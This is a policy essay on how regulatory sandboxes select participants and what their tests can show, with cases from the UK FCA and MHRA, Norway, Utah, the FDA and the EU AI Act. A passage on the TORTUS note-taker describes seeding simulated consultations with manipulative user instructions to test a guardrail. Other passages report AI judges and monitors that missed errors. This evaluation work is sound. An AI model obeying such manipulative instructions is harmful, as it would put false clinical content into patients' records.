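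Respondents also wanted the FCA to keep AI Live Testing separate from ordinary supervision. Firms might then be more open about problems, and supervisors who had not worked with those firms could judge the problems independently. But if the testing team kept serious problems to itself, the separation would weaken supervision. The revised terms do not commit the FCA to this separation, and they allow it to ask for monitoring data and to remove a firm at any time.

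Participants can describe their experience as they like. Aveni (2026), a compliance software company in the first Supercharged Sandbox cohort, acknowledges in an article that taking part does not amount to FCA approval, but also writes that "the Sandbox proved the assurance approach" behind its product for monitoring AI agents. It promotes its own specialised models and claims, without giving data, that general-purpose models reach only about 70% of the quality a UK regulator would accept. A customer who trusts the FCA could easily mistake these claims for the regulator's view.

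Aveni describes the Supercharged Sandbox and AI Live Testing as a pipeline, and it planned to apply to AI Live Testing next. Few firms, if any, have so far moved from one to the other. None of the companies named in the first Supercharged Sandbox cohort appears in the second AI Live Testing cohort, although the sandbox cohort finished while applications for that testing cohort were open. A sandbox place therefore did not guarantee a place in AI Live Testing, but without the list of applicants it is impossible to tell whether it helped.

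### Spain and Norway

Spain's AI sandbox covers systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, which can include software for hiring staff or diagnosing patients. The government set out the admission criteria in a 2023 royal decree, so applicants could read them in advance. As in the UK, the criteria alone do not show how officials chose among the applicants.

Ponce Solé notes that Spanish public authorities increasingly want their own sandbox because it makes them look modern. An authority with that motive may prefer projects that will look good when announced.

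The Norwegian data protection authority, Datatilsynet, began working with its first sandbox participants in 2021. It advises organisations on how privacy law applies to their AI projects but does not exempt them from it. In the first round, it chose four of 25 applicants (16%), close to the FCA's rates. Two were private companies, Secure Practice in cybersecurity and Age Labs in biotechnology. The other two were public bodies: NAV (the national welfare agency) and KS (the association of local authorities), which had a project on analysing pupils' learning.

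A public body such as a welfare agency can have a strong interest in a favourable answer from a privacy regulator, even though it has no profits to protect. If it persuaded the regulator to be lenient, this would not be capture by industry, but the people whose records it holds usually cannot switch to another agency.

NAV, Norway's welfare agency, wanted to predict how long people on sick leave would be away from work, so that its staff could decide who needed a meeting. Datatilsynet, the country's data protection authority, publishes a report on each project. In this one, it accepted that NAV had a legal basis for using such a tool to support decisions, but found it much less certain that the law allowed NAV to train the tool on people's records. Its willingness to publish that doubt suggests that it wasn't only trying to make its chosen projects succeed.

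## AI testing in medicine

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has published detailed test results from its sandbox, the AI Airlock. They include error rates for several products, so they come closer to safety evidence than anything the FCA has released from its AI programs. But the MHRA set up the Airlock to find out where its rules are unclear for AI, not to decide whether particular products are safe. The tests were also designed not to affect patient care, so they could not directly measure harm to patients.

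### How the MHRA chose products

The MHRA accepted applications to the pilot for two weeks in autumn 2024 and received about 40, according to its *AI Airlock Sandbox Programme Report*. Two members of the Airlock team reviewed each application independently and took any disagreement to a group discussion. The team shortlisted nine applicants, interviewed them and chose five. One of the five went into administration, which left four.

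The criteria, which resembled the FCA's, were a potential benefit to patients, innovation, a regulatory problem worth studying and readiness for a trial. Applicants who wanted to do more than attend a workshop also needed their own data and testing environment. This probably favoured developers who already had a hospital partner.

Thirty of the 39 applicants in the MHRA's breakdown had no more than 50 employees, and only two were large companies. The MHRA suggests that large organisations may have needed more than two weeks to get internal approval. Philips won a place, so at least one of the two large companies succeeded, compared with at most four of the other 37 applicants. If the five places had been drawn at random, at least one large company would have won a place about 24% of the time, so Philips's selection is not evidence of favouritism.

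The MHRA received 51 applications for the second phase, which ran from April 2025 to May 2026, and chose seven (14%). The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) describes a "portfolio approach", in which the team picked groups of products that raised the same regulatory question. This is a sensible way to study a question from several angles, but a good application could fail because it didn't fit a group.

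About seven applications (14%) were for products already on the market. At least three of the seven products chosen were already in use, which would happen only about 5% of the time in a random draw. The comparison is rough, because one of the three developers mainly wanted to explore future features and may have described its product as a prototype. But officials may well have preferred products with existing users and data, which are easier to test. If so, the results are less informative about products that never launch.

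NHS England, which oversees the health service in England, won a place for its own software and had a representative on the Governance Board, which approved the final selection. Board members in the pilot signed declarations of interest, and the second phase kept the same basic structure, but the MHRA does not report whether NHS England's representative stayed out of the decision. This unusually close tie doesn't show favouritism, since a tool meant for use across many hospitals is an obvious candidate. The MHRA could still easily publish how it handled the conflict.

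### What counts as a real-world test

The Airlock has three kinds of test. In a simulation, experts discuss a product and imagined scenarios in a workshop, without needing to run the software. In a virtual test, the developer runs the software on stored or synthetic data. In a real-world test, the software runs where people would normally use it, but separately from decisions about patients. The MHRA stresses that even a real-world test is not a clinical investigation, a formal study that tests a device on patients.

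In the second phase, all seven products went through a workshop, and for four of them that was the only test:

| Product | What it does | Main question | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORTUS | Writes notes from consultations | When does a note-taker start to influence medical decisions? | Simulated and real consultations |
| PANProfiler Colorectal | Looks for a genetic feature of bowel cancer in tissue images | How should accuracy be measured, and which updates need new approval? | Stored images from 791 patients |
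| Safe Summarisation | Summarises hospital notes | How can NHS England update the AI model safely? | Synthetic notes |
| Nu | Coaches people on a weight-loss program | When does a wellbeing app become a medical device? | Workshop only |
| Eye2Gene | Predicts the genetic cause of eye disease from scans | How can a developer monitor accuracy when patients are few? | Workshop only |
| DeepX AI | Helps to prioritise suspicious skin lesions | How can a developer detect poor accuracy on some skin tones? | Workshop only |
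| Octopath | Looks for signs of cancer in tissue images | How should regulators judge software that finds more than experts do? | Workshop only |

The MHRA writes that the first three products all went through virtual and real-world testing. But according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026), which the developers wrote, only TORTUS processed real consultations as they took place. Panakeia, which makes PANProfiler, states that it did no real-world testing, and NHS England writes that all its evidence came from a simulated environment with synthetic data.

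The developers also carried out all the tests and analyses of the second phase themselves, while the MHRA helped choose the questions and advised on methods. The error rates are therefore each company's measurements of its own product, not the regulator's. The results could still be accurate, and several developers reported findings that were awkward for them.

### No errors in 436 answers

The pilot's most impressive result came from SmartGuideline, AutoMedica's tool for answering doctors' questions using official guidelines. In February 2025, doctors put questions to either SmartGuideline or ChatGPT-4o, a general-purpose model since replaced by newer ones, without knowing which they were using. Human reviewers checked 436 answers from each. They found hallucinations (plausible but false statements, or ones that the sources didn't support) in 23 of ChatGPT's answers (5.3%) and in none of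 SmartGuideline's.

This is good evidence that SmartGuideline hallucinated less often than ChatGPT-4o on these questions, but not that SmartGuideline never hallucinates. By the 3/n rule, zero hallucinations in 436 answers is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.7%. At that rate, 100,000 questions from doctors would produce almost 700 hallucinated answers.

The questions also came from the guidelines and drug information that SmartGuideline was built to search. Doctors on a ward may ask vaguer questions, or ones that the guidelines don't cover. Even in the test, wording affected whether the tool gave an answer. It could list the signs that a patient with a leg ulcer needs a referral, but gave no answer when a doctor asked for the "referral criteria".

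The risk score is harder to defend than the test. The MHRA report describes a standard method that multiplies an error's likelihood by its severity. The report gives SmartGuideline's hallucinations the lowest score for both, on the grounds that there were none. But a false statement about a drug dose would be just as dangerous from SmartGuideline as from ChatGPT, whose hallucinations scored 3 for severity. With that severity score, SmartGuideline's overall score would be 6 instead of 2. This is still below ChatGPT's 9, but it would weaken the case for calling SmartGuideline "low clinical risk".

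OncoFlow, which prepares information for meetings about cancer patients, worked with more realistic material. Its developer used 12,000 anonymised pathology and radiology reports from breast cancer patients at one London hospital trust. The best version extracted the relevant details with up to 90% accuracy. The tool hallucinated at a rate of 3.4%. The report calls this rate low, although it rated about 5% as a moderate likelihood in the SmartGuideline test. The report doesn't give the number of outputs behind the 3.4%, so readers can't tell how precise the figure is.

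The other two pilot projects examined ways of checking AI. Newton's Tree worked on a dashboard that monitors AI products in hospitals, partly by recording how often staff agree with them. Very high agreement could mean that the AI is accurate or that staff have stopped checking it. The developer had no established way to decide which changes in the figures should trigger an alarm.

Philips tested whether one AI model could grade another's summaries of radiology reports. Two radiologists agreed with 84% of the AI judge's grades for clarity but only 65% for completeness. The judge also gave higher marks to summaries that recommended further action, even when the radiologists thought the recommendation was inappropriate. AI judges save a lot of human work, and two of the main tests in the second phase relied on them despite the weakness Philips had found.

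### An AI note-taker in simulated and real consultations

The most useful evidence about whether controlled tests predict what happens in practice comes from TORTUS, because its developer ran nearly the same test in both settings. TORTUS transcribes a consultation and writes a clinical note, which the doctor must check before saving. Sometimes the note contains something nobody said. One note recorded that the doctor had advised the patient to seek help if symptoms got worse, but the transcript contained no such advice.

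The developer tested two protections by running the consultations with each one on and off. The Shell compares the draft note with the transcript and removes or rewrites unsupported statements. The Context Guardrail screens instructions that users type in, such as a request to add a likely diagnosis. An AI judge decided whether any unsupported statement could affect a diagnosis, a prescription or another medical decision. The table shows the share of notes with at least one such statement.

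| Protections switched on | Simulated consultations | Real consultations |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 56% | 39% |
| Context Guardrail only | 42% | 30% |
| Shell only | 13% | 17% |
| Both | 10% | 20% |

The simulation overstated how often the unprotected software produced notes with potentially influential errors and understated how often the protected software did. With both protections on, real notes were twice as likely as simulated ones to contain such an error. A regulator who saw only the simulated results would have expected the protections to reduce the number of affected notes by about four-fifths, but in practice they reduced it by about half.

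The Context Guardrail's effect on notes from real consultations was not statistically significant, partly because real users rarely try to manipulate the software, so the guardrail had little to catch. By contrast, the developer had added a problematic instruction to every simulated consultation. Real consultations also varied more than simulated ones in sound quality and in how users worked. The MHRA concluded that controlled testing alone does not represent real performance well enough, and that developers should plan their monitoring before launch.

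The 20% figure describes drafts before a doctor has checked them, and many of the unsupported statements may have been trivial, so it is not a rate of harm. An AI judge decided each case, and the Philips test gives some reason to doubt such judges. The figure also doesn't apply to AI note-takers in general, because TORTUS volunteered for the test and already had a system for removing hallucinations, which some competitors may lack.

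The benefit of the doctor's check is also unclear. Participants in the MHRA's workshop expected users to read notes less carefully as the software proved reliable. With the protections on, only about 1.2% of the passages in an average real note contained a potentially influential error, so a doctor could read many correct passages before reaching a wrong one. The MHRA therefore advises developers not to treat human review as a fixed protection. A test that lasts a few months may end before doctors become less careful.

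Some doctors pointed out that their own notes also contain errors and that they could not promise more than 99% accuracy. The test did not measure the error rate of notes written without AI, which is needed for a fair judgement about safety.

### Stored images and synthetic notes

Panakeia tested PANProfiler on tissue images from 791 patients at one hospital in Leeds. The software looks for a defect in how cancer cells repair their DNA, which laboratories normally detect with a separate test. The person running the software didn't know the laboratory results. Panakeia reports that the software caught 97.86% of the positive cases (its sensitivity).

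The other published figures suggest that the 97.86% is the share of positive images the software classified correctly, 274 of 280. Those 280 were among the 2,109 images for which it gave a definite answer. The percentage leaves out the remaining fifth of the 2,636 images, which were the hardest for the software to classify. Leaving them out is reasonable if those cases go to the laboratory as usual. The percentage also counts images rather than patients, although several images often came from the same patient and only about 95 patients had the defect. The published margin of error, from 95.4% to 99.2%, seems to treat every image as a separate case, so it is probably too narrow.

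This test still came closer to an ordinary accuracy study than any other Airlock test. It used real patients' samples, an independent reference test and a blinded operator. But it can't establish how the software performs at hospitals with other scanners or staining methods, which the workshop participants identified as a major source of variation.

Panakeia also compared two versions of the software to examine when an update needs new approval. The newer version gave a definite answer for 81% of images, up from 54%. The percentages imply that each version missed three positive images, which is too few errors to show that the versions are equally safe.

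NHS England tested Safe Summarisation mainly to check whether monitoring would detect changes. It replaced the underlying AI model with a newer one, and its measures correctly detected that the summaries had become more complete but harder to read. It then added an invented disease to the synthetic notes to see whether the monitoring would respond.

The monitoring did not react to a disease that was missing from the summarizing model's knowledge, because the model could infer the meaning from the rest of the note. The AI judge had the same gap, so it flagged no problem. The results changed visibly only after NHS England removed the symptoms and other details from the notes. The finding is valuable even though the notes were synthetic, because showing that monitoring can fail in this way does not require measuring how often it does.

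NHS England had also planned to study whether doctors would come to rely too much on the summaries, but dropped this for lack of time and because the tool had no established users. It concluded that the method for managing updates was "plausible and internally consistent, rather than proven in live conditions".

### From the tests to new rules

The MHRA made 31 recommendations. About a third were for new or updated guidance, and in most of the others the MHRA asked manufacturers and the organisations that certify devices to change their own practices. Developers particularly wanted the recommendation on predetermined change control plans. Under such a plan, a developer agrees in advance which updates it may make and what evidence each one needs, so it does not have to seek approval every time. Draft regulations that included these plans appeared during the reporting stage.

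Companies asked for lighter treatment of updates and the rules moved in that direction, which a critic might see as capture. But the idea did not come from the Airlock, because the MHRA had already published principles for these plans with regulators in the United States and Canada. Patients may also benefit if developers can correct faults faster. The draft provisions cover only products that an approved body (an outside organisation that certifies medical devices) has to check. They exclude PANProfiler's category and the lowest risk class, which already includes TORTUS and in which NHS England intends to register its tool. The three developers that did the most testing would therefore not benefit directly.

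TORTUS's developer suggested that all makers of AI note-takers consider a system for reducing hallucinations. This would suit the developer, which already has one. The MHRA reported that such systems had worked in the test, but did not recommend requiring them. It did ask developers to monitor whether human review remains effective, which would add to their work.

The Airlock also gave officials more sources of information than a test with one firm would, because its workshops included doctors, patient representatives, academics and other regulators. But some participants told the outside evaluator, the research agency Woodnewton, that people with more regulatory expertise had dominated the discussion and that patients and clinicians should have a larger role. Woodnewton assessed how well the program worked for those involved and did not recheck the developers' results.

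The Airlock's technical experts thought tests should last 6 to 12 months, compared with about five in the second phase. According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock* page, tests will be longer in the third phase, which the agency announced in October 2026. That phase focuses on monitoring devices after launch, and both academics and manufacturers can apply.

### Mental health chatbots

The problem of self-selection is sharper in the mental health Airlock, which the MHRA launched on 23 November 2026. The MHRA runs it with the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which assesses whether treatments are worth using in the health service. The charity Wellcome funds the wider program. The aim is to work out how regulators should evaluate AI products for mental health, so the Airlock again looks for problems rather than measuring how common they are.

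The MHRA cites research suggesting that 37% of adults have used an AI chatbot for help with their mental health or wellbeing. Whether such a chatbot counts as a medical device depends largely on its purpose. A company that presents its chatbot as a general companion has little reason to apply to the MHRA's sandbox, even if many of its users are seriously unwell. The sandbox could therefore attract the developers most willing to accept medical regulation and miss some of the most widely used products.

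The workshop on Nu, the weight-loss coach, suggests that a company's description of its product is a poor guide to what the product does. Participants at first gave weight to disclaimers and the wording of claims. When they saw specific examples, they paid more attention to what the product did, such as explaining a patient's own blood results. Officials could also look at specific examples of what chatbots do when their makers never apply to a testing program, at least if the public can use those chatbots.

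### What 100 or 500 prescriptions can show

Utah has gone further than the MHRA by letting AI make decisions that directly affect patients. In October 2026, a state-approved pilot began in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

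Oversight loosens in stages. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it takes effect. For patients 101 to 500, a doctor reviews the decisions afterwards. From then on, doctors check only a weekly sample.

If doctors found no errors among the first 100 patients, they could rule out an error rate above about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence. If they found none among all 500, the limit would fall to 0.6%, which could still mean 600 wrong prescriptions among 100,000 patients. If they found one error among the 500, the limit would be just under 1%.

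An error that affects one patient in 1,000 has about a 10% chance of appearing among the first 100 patients and a 39% chance of appearing among the first 500. Later checks may not help much. If doctors review 20 prescriptions a week and one in 200 is wrong, they have only about a 10% chance of seeing a wrong one in any given week.

Doctors who review records may also miss some errors. They can notice an unsuitable cream, but perhaps not a wrong diagnosis if the patient left out a symptom. A bad skin reaction would show up only if someone followed up with the patients.

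These limits matter less for acne creams than for most drugs, because the worst outcomes are usually mild. Five hundred patients may be enough to find common faults in a product with such a narrow purpose, but would give much weaker support for extending the same schedule to riskier drugs. Utah already lets another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications. If doctors checked 500 of those renewals, they would see an average of only two or three per drug.

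Unlike the Airlock's workshops, a schedule that removes doctors' checks after a fixed number of patients depends on an estimate of how common errors are. The regulator therefore needs to set both the number of patients and how many errors, and of what kind, would keep the checks in place.

### The FDA's nine volunteers

In 2017, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) started a software precertification pilot. It wanted to assess developers first, and then give products from trustworthy developers a lighter review. More than 100 companies expressed interest, and the FDA chose nine. They ranged from Apple, Samsung and Johnson & Johnson to Tidepool, a small non-profit that makes software for people with diabetes.

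The FDA wanted companies of different sizes, but it also asked for a record of developing good software. Choosing companies with good records made sense for learning what good developers do, but it was a poor way to test whether the assessment could distinguish them from bad ones, because companies with bad records were unlikely to volunteer or be accepted.

In its final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), the FDA concluded that the approach was not practical under its existing legal powers. Even with new powers, it would have needed evidence that companies with high scores later sold safer products. The nine companies that volunteered for the pilot could help the FDA design the assessment, but they were too few and too carefully chosen to provide that evidence.

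## Rules that limit discretion over admission

The FDA could have chosen its nine companies by lottery or admitted every developer that met published conditions. Either rule would have made admission fairer, but neither would have brought in careless developers. Similarly, most remedies either help prevent capture, for example by stopping officials from favouring their friends, or improve the evidence, but not both.

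### Scores and reasons for refusal

The least restrictive rule leaves the decision with officials but requires them to record how they reached it. Under this rule, the regulator publishes a weight for each criterion, two officials score every application separately, and each applicant receives its scores with reasons. The MHRA already has two people review each application, but the FCA gives no detailed feedback to firms that fail its first screening.

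Scoring applications on each criterion makes favouritism harder to hide. An official who wants to admit a friend's firm has to score it above its rivals and explain why, and a colleague or a court can check the explanation against the application. The regulator could also publish how start-ups and banks scored on each criterion without naming them.

Scores would also let researchers compare firms that narrowly got in with firms that narrowly missed out. The comparison fails if reviewers know the pass mark and raise a favoured firm's score to reach it. Officials could avoid this by finalising all the scores before setting the pass mark. A small program would still need many rounds to collect enough firms near the pass mark.

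The staff time needed to give refused applicants reasons seems manageable. If the FCA had refused 120 of its 142 applicants in 2025/26 and each set of reasons had taken three hours, the work would have occupied one person for about ten weeks. A bigger problem is that once the scoring weights are public, firms that can afford advisers will tailor their applications to them, which helps established firms. Giving reasons also invites legal challenges, and officials worried about them may write letters too vague to be useful.

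Scoring applicants does not make participants more typical, and may make them less so. ZEVEDI (2026), a German research centre that ran a pilot AI sandbox with two use cases, recommends clear selection criteria because sandboxes are meant to promote "exemplary cases". Clear criteria are fairer to applicants, but criteria that favour exemplary products select atypical ones, so the more faithfully officials apply them, the less the tests reveal about other products.

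### A lottery among qualified applicants

A regulator can give up the final choice of participants by using a lottery. Officials check which applicants meet published minimum conditions, then select at random from those that do. The British Academy has awarded some small research grants this way since 2022.

Suppose 100 firms apply for 20 places and 60 of them qualify. A lottery gives each of the 60 a one in three chance, regardless of its directors' connections. Officials could still show favour when deciding who qualifies. If they wrongly disqualified 30 of the 60, a favoured firm's chance would double to two in three. The conditions should therefore be as factual as possible, such as having the money to finish the test and a working complaints process, and disqualified firms should be able to appeal. The regulator would also have to limit each corporate group to one entry, because otherwise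 a bank could improve its chances by applying through five subsidiaries.

The 40 qualified firms that lose the draw form the fair comparison group that the UK funding studies lacked. They met the same conditions as the winners, so the two groups differ only by chance. If 45% of the 20 winners and 30% of the 40 losers raised money in the following year, the margin of error on that 15-point gap would be about 26 points either way, so a single round would be inconclusive. Five such rounds would reduce the margin to about 12 points, which is small enough to detect the gap. The FCA turned down 244 applicants to its first five cohorts, so lotteries on this scale would have been possible if enough of them had qualified.

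Researchers would have to keep the winners and losers in the groups as drawn, including winners who never test. Some won't, as happened with nine of the first 50 firms in the UK, and leaving them out would remove weak firms from the winners but not the losers. Suppose the winners do 12 points better than the losers on average, and 80% of the winners tested. If the whole benefit comes from testing, the effect on firms that tested is 12 divided by 0.8, or 15 points. But admission alone may impress investors, in which case the 15-point estimate is wrong, though 12 points is still a sound estimate of the effect of winning a place.

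A lottery improves evidence about safety much less, because it can draw only from firms that applied. In the earlier invented market of 1,000 products, the average product harmed 5% of its customers, and 40 careful and 40 ordinary products applied. Suppose 36 of the careful products and 24 of the ordinary ones met the minimum conditions. A lottery among those 60 would admit products that harm 3.0% of customers on average, compared with 2.7% for those officials chose at their discretion. The lottery therefore removes only 0.3 points of the 2.3-point gap between the market average and the products officials chose. The other 2 points come from who applied and who qualified.

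The main drawback of a lottery is that officials can no longer pick the products they would learn most from. A regulator drafting a rule on stablecoins might draw four issuers with nearly identical designs. It could reduce this risk by holding separate draws, such as ten places for start-ups, five for established firms and five for products relevant to a planned rule. Each draw would still be fair, and researchers could compare admitted and rejected applicants within each group.

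Investors would read less into admission if they knew it was decided by lottery. That would make competition fairer, but firms that want a place mainly for their reputation might stop applying. It is debatable whether the regulator should mind, since those firms may have the least to learn from a test.

### Broad entry and Australia's class exemption

Knight and Mitchell see sandbox places as privileges and propose broad entry. Relief no longer puts a firm's rivals at a disadvantage if they can get it on the same terms. The fullest version of this approach is a class exemption, which applies automatically to every firm that meets published conditions.

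The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) introduced a licensing exemption for fintech firms in December 2016. A firm without a financial services licence could notify ASIC and then test certain services for up to 12 months, without a panel judging whether its idea was new or whether it needed help. The exemption mainly covered advising on and dealing in fairly simple products that other companies had issued. The firm could serve no more than 100 retail customers, and its customers' total exposure could not exceed A$5 million. It also needed a way to compensate customers and resolve disputes.

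This left officials almost no opportunity to favour any firm at entry. Firms probably also gained little certification effect, because investors could infer from a firm's use of the exemption only that it believed it met the conditions.

Limiting discretion has serious drawbacks for the regulator. Officials who don't help design the tests can't ensure that the tests measure what a future rule depends on. A limit of 100 customers also makes each test weak evidence, since a record with no incidents would rule out only risks above about 3%. The caps restrict the harm each firm can do but not the total, which an official could control by setting the number of places. If 50 firms had used the exemption at once, they could have served 5,000 retail customers with A$250 million at risk.

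In practice, only a handful of firms used the exemption in its first years, and ASIC proposed keeping it in a December 2017 consultation. The exemption's conditions may have been too narrow to cover most products. Firms may also have wanted contact with the regulator, or its apparent approval, more than relief from licensing. The FCA's sandbox was much harder to enter but received 501 applications over seven cohorts. That fits the second explanation, though the markets differ in size and the programs in scope.

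Since the Australian government broadened the scheme on 1 September 2020, firms can test a wider range of services for up to 24 months, but they must also satisfy an innovation test and show a net benefit to the public. Both tests involve judgement, so Australia moved partway back to case-by-case entry. Other regulators would probably face the same pressure, because a rule that admits firms automatically has to be safe for the worst firm that qualifies. Its drafters therefore keep it narrow, and if they widen it, they will want someone to check who is using it.

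### Exit reports, outside evaluators and random samples

The remedies described so far change which firms enter the program. A regulator can also improve what it learns and what outsiders can check, regardless of which firms it admits.

CIPL, a data-policy think tank with many corporate members, recommends that regulators publish exit reports or summaries of them (CIPL, 2025). Publication lets rivals see how the regulator interpreted a rule and lets critics compare a later policy with the test behind it. Both benefits depend on publishing the failures too. Suppose ten firms run tests and three of the tests go badly. If six of the seven successful firms agree to publication but only one of the other three does, readers see one bad test in seven (14%) instead of three in ten (30%).

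A regulator could make publication of test results a condition of entry. A short standard form would be enough. It would give the number of customers, the errors found, the safeguards in place, any rule that officials relaxed and whether the test ended early. Firms have a legitimate interest in protecting trade secrets, and delaying publication by about a year would partly meet it. Some firms would still stay away, and those expecting bad results have the most reason to, so compulsory publication may make self-selection worse.

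Outside evaluators address a different weakness, which is that officials judge tests run by firms they chose themselves. To be useful, an evaluator would have to agree the measures before the test starts, see the raw data and be free to publish an unwelcome result. Hiring an outsider is not enough by itself. The Airlock's evaluator, for example, did not recheck the developers' figures. An evaluator that hopes for the regulator's next contract also has a reason to be lenient, so a public audit office or a parliamentary committee might be better placed to appoint one. A full evaluation of a test with 200 customers could cost more than the test itself, so regulators could reserve full evaluations for tests they plan to cite when loosening a rule.

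These rules don't cover firms that never apply, so the regulator has to sample products from outside the program. In the invented market of 1,000 products, inspectors who accurately measured 50 products chosen at random would usually estimate the harm rate to within about 0.6 percentage points of its true value, 5%. The estimate from the 14 products in the sandbox was 2.6 points too low.

The sample must be compulsory, because firms that could decline would make it self-selected again. Financial regulators can generally demand information from the firms they license, but not always from a company that denies needing a licence. They can still test such a company's product if it is open to the public, as most chatbots are. Inspections burden firms that didn't apply to be tested, and they reveal less about how a product works than months of joint testing. The two methods work well together because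 regulators can find a fault in a sandbox and then use a random sample to measure how common it is.

### Cooling-off periods

A cooling-off period bars officials from taking certain jobs for a time after they leave, so that a case officer has less reason to go easy on a future employer. It is probably the least burdensome remedy if it covers only the firms the officer handled. An officer who has handled 10 of the 500 firms that are hiring would lose 2% of potential employers for a year or two. A ban on the whole industry would rule out all 500, and regulators already struggle to recruit technical staff.

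The rule does not address officials who sincerely adopt a firm's view and do not want to work there. Moving case officers between firms might help with that, but it would lose what they have learned about each product. Neither measure affects admission unless it also covers the officials on the selection panel, who may never meet the firms again but could still hope to work for one.

### What the EU AI Act requires

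The AI Act combines several of these remedies but leaves gaps where they matter most. The law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) has published the Act's text with the July 2026 amendments marked. The table classifies the main sandbox provisions by likely effect.

| Provision | Effect on favouritism | Effect on evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Entry is open to any provider that meets "transparent and fair" criteria | Limits it, depending on how factual the criteria are | None |
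| Access must be broad and equal and "keep up with demand" | Limits it, if authorities have enough staff | May bring in more varied firms |
| Small firms get priority and normally pay nothing | Offsets the advantages of size, but not of connections | Shifts the sample towards small firms |
| Authorities decide within three months | None | None |
| Authorities write an exit report for each participant | None | Improves it inside government, and outside only if published |
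| Authorities publish annual reports that cover incidents | None | Improves it |
| Participants that follow the plan and guidance in good faith face no fines under the Act | None | May make firms more open about problems |

The Act's rule on entry is similar to a class exemption, because a sandbox must admit any provider "who fulfils eligibility and selection criteria". How much this limits officials' discretion depends on the criteria. If the criteria require a system to be innovative, officials must still judge each case. The Act also does not specify what an authority should do when more firms qualify than it can supervise. A lottery seems compatible with the text, provided that small firms get priority.

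Authorities must tell applicants their decision within three months, but the sandbox articles do not require them to give reasons for a refusal, hear an appeal or publish the number of firms they turn away. National administrative law may impose some of these duties. The annual reports must cover incidents, best practice and lessons learned, but they do not have to include admissions statistics.

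The European Commission is supposed to supply the missing detail in an implementing act, a binding set of rules under the main law. It consulted on a draft until 30 December 2025, according to CADE's *The European Commission launches consultation on draft rules for AI regulatory sandboxes*. The EDPS, the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, noted in its formal comments in March that Article 3 of the draft sets out the application and selection criteria (EDPS, 2026). Marcelin reports that the Commission had not adopted an implementing act by 1 April. The July amendments then required the act to also cover how sandboxes are governed and how data protection authorities take part.

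Priority for small firms is the clearest attempt to stop incumbents from taking the places in sandboxes. National sandboxes must give priority to small and medium-sized companies that have an office or branch in the EU and meet the criteria. The EU generally defines these as companies with fewer than 250 employees. The rule does not address connections to regulators, since a start-up founded by a former regulator gets the same priority as any other.

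Since July, the EU's AI Office has also been allowed to set up its own sandbox, where priority extends to "small mid-caps", companies with fewer than 750 employees. The recitals to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explain that this sandbox would mostly cover AI systems whose maker also develops the underlying general-purpose model, or that are part of very large online platforms. Few small companies develop such models, so the priority rule may have little effect, and the largest AI companies could get many of the places without any official favouring them.

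### The legal weight of an EU test

The authority running an EU sandbox gives participants an exit report and, on request, written proof of the activities they completed successfully. Firms can use both to help show that they comply with the Act. Market surveillance authorities and notified bodies, the organisations that certify products before sale, must take the documents "positively into account" and speed up their assessments "to a reasonable extent". Under the Commission's draft, an exit report is not a declaration of conformity, so it does not replace certification.

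This turns part of the certification effect into law. A rival with an equally safe product but no exit report may wait longer for approval. The Act therefore makes a place more valuable while leaving officials some discretion over who gets one, a combination that worries Knight and Mitchell. The main protection against this risk is the duty to keep up with demand, which an authority with a small budget will struggle to meet.

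Exit reports also carry the same legal effects in every member state, which is convenient for firms but could weaken supervision. Marcelin warns that providers may choose less stringent sandboxes, and uniform recognition gives them more reason to do so because a report from a lenient authority counts everywhere. Firms with problems to hide would then gather in the sandboxes least likely to detect them. This could happen without regulatory capture, though an authority that wanted to attract companies might also relax its standards.

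Outsiders will see the exit reports only if both the firm and the authority agree to publish them. Even the Commission needs the firm's agreement to read one. An authority could avoid this by asking applicants to consent before it admits them, but the Act does not require it to.

The Act's provisions have mixed implications for capture. Data protection authorities must help supervise any system that processes personal data, which gives officials a second opinion from colleagues who did not choose the firm. Sandboxes should also involve researchers, standards bodies and testing facilities, although the Act's list of examples does not mention consumer groups. But the Act instructs authorities to use their discretion "with the objective of supporting innovation", so an official who gives a participant the benefit of the doubt may simply be following the law. To call this capture under Carpenter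 and Moss's definition, a critic would have to show that industry was responsible for that instruction.

### Testing outside the EU sandboxes

The Act also lets providers test without a sandbox place, under rules that partly resemble Australia's exemption. A provider of a high-risk system can test it in real conditions after submitting a plan to the national market surveillance authority. If the authority does not reply within 30 days, the provider can treat the plan as approved, unless national law rules out silent approval. Most providers must register the test in an EU database. A test can last up to six months and can be extended once, by up to six more. The July amendments opened this route to AI in products such as machinery and medical devices.

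No panel ranks the applicants or asks whether their products are new, so officials have little opportunity to favor particular firms. The route could also improve the evidence, because providers must report serious incidents and notify the authority of the final outcome, and inspectors can make unannounced visits. An authority could use the resulting records to check whether firms in its sandbox do better than firms testing outside it.

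The comparison would not cover the whole market, because firms decide whether to test in real conditions and a careless firm may choose not to. In most cases, participants must also give informed consent, and they can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. The FCA warned in 2015 that asking for consent can distort the results, but the protection it gives people probably justifies the distortion.

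### The 2026 Council Recommendation

On 9 September 2026, the Commission proposed a Council Recommendation on common principles for sandboxes. The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026) reported on 4 December that member states had agreed on it. The Recommendation is not binding. According to Europalov, a Norwegian site that follows EU law, the proposal covered areas that EU legislation did not yet address. Sandboxes under the AI Act therefore keep their own rules.

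As reported, the text calls for member states to set clear conditions for taking part, which could include eligibility criteria, liability and an exit strategy for bringing the product to market. This would limit favouritism a little, since published criteria are harder to bend than unwritten ones. The reported text does not cover how to choose among eligible firms or what to tell those rejected. It also calls for governments to keep the administrative burden low, which officials could cite to avoid writing detailed refusals.

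The text is more promising on evidence. It includes guidance on collecting and analysing the results of experiments, and encourages joint guidance on how to evaluate sandboxes. If ten countries each tested three firms' delivery robots and recorded accidents in the same way, researchers could study the robots of all 30 firms together, though the firms would still be volunteers.

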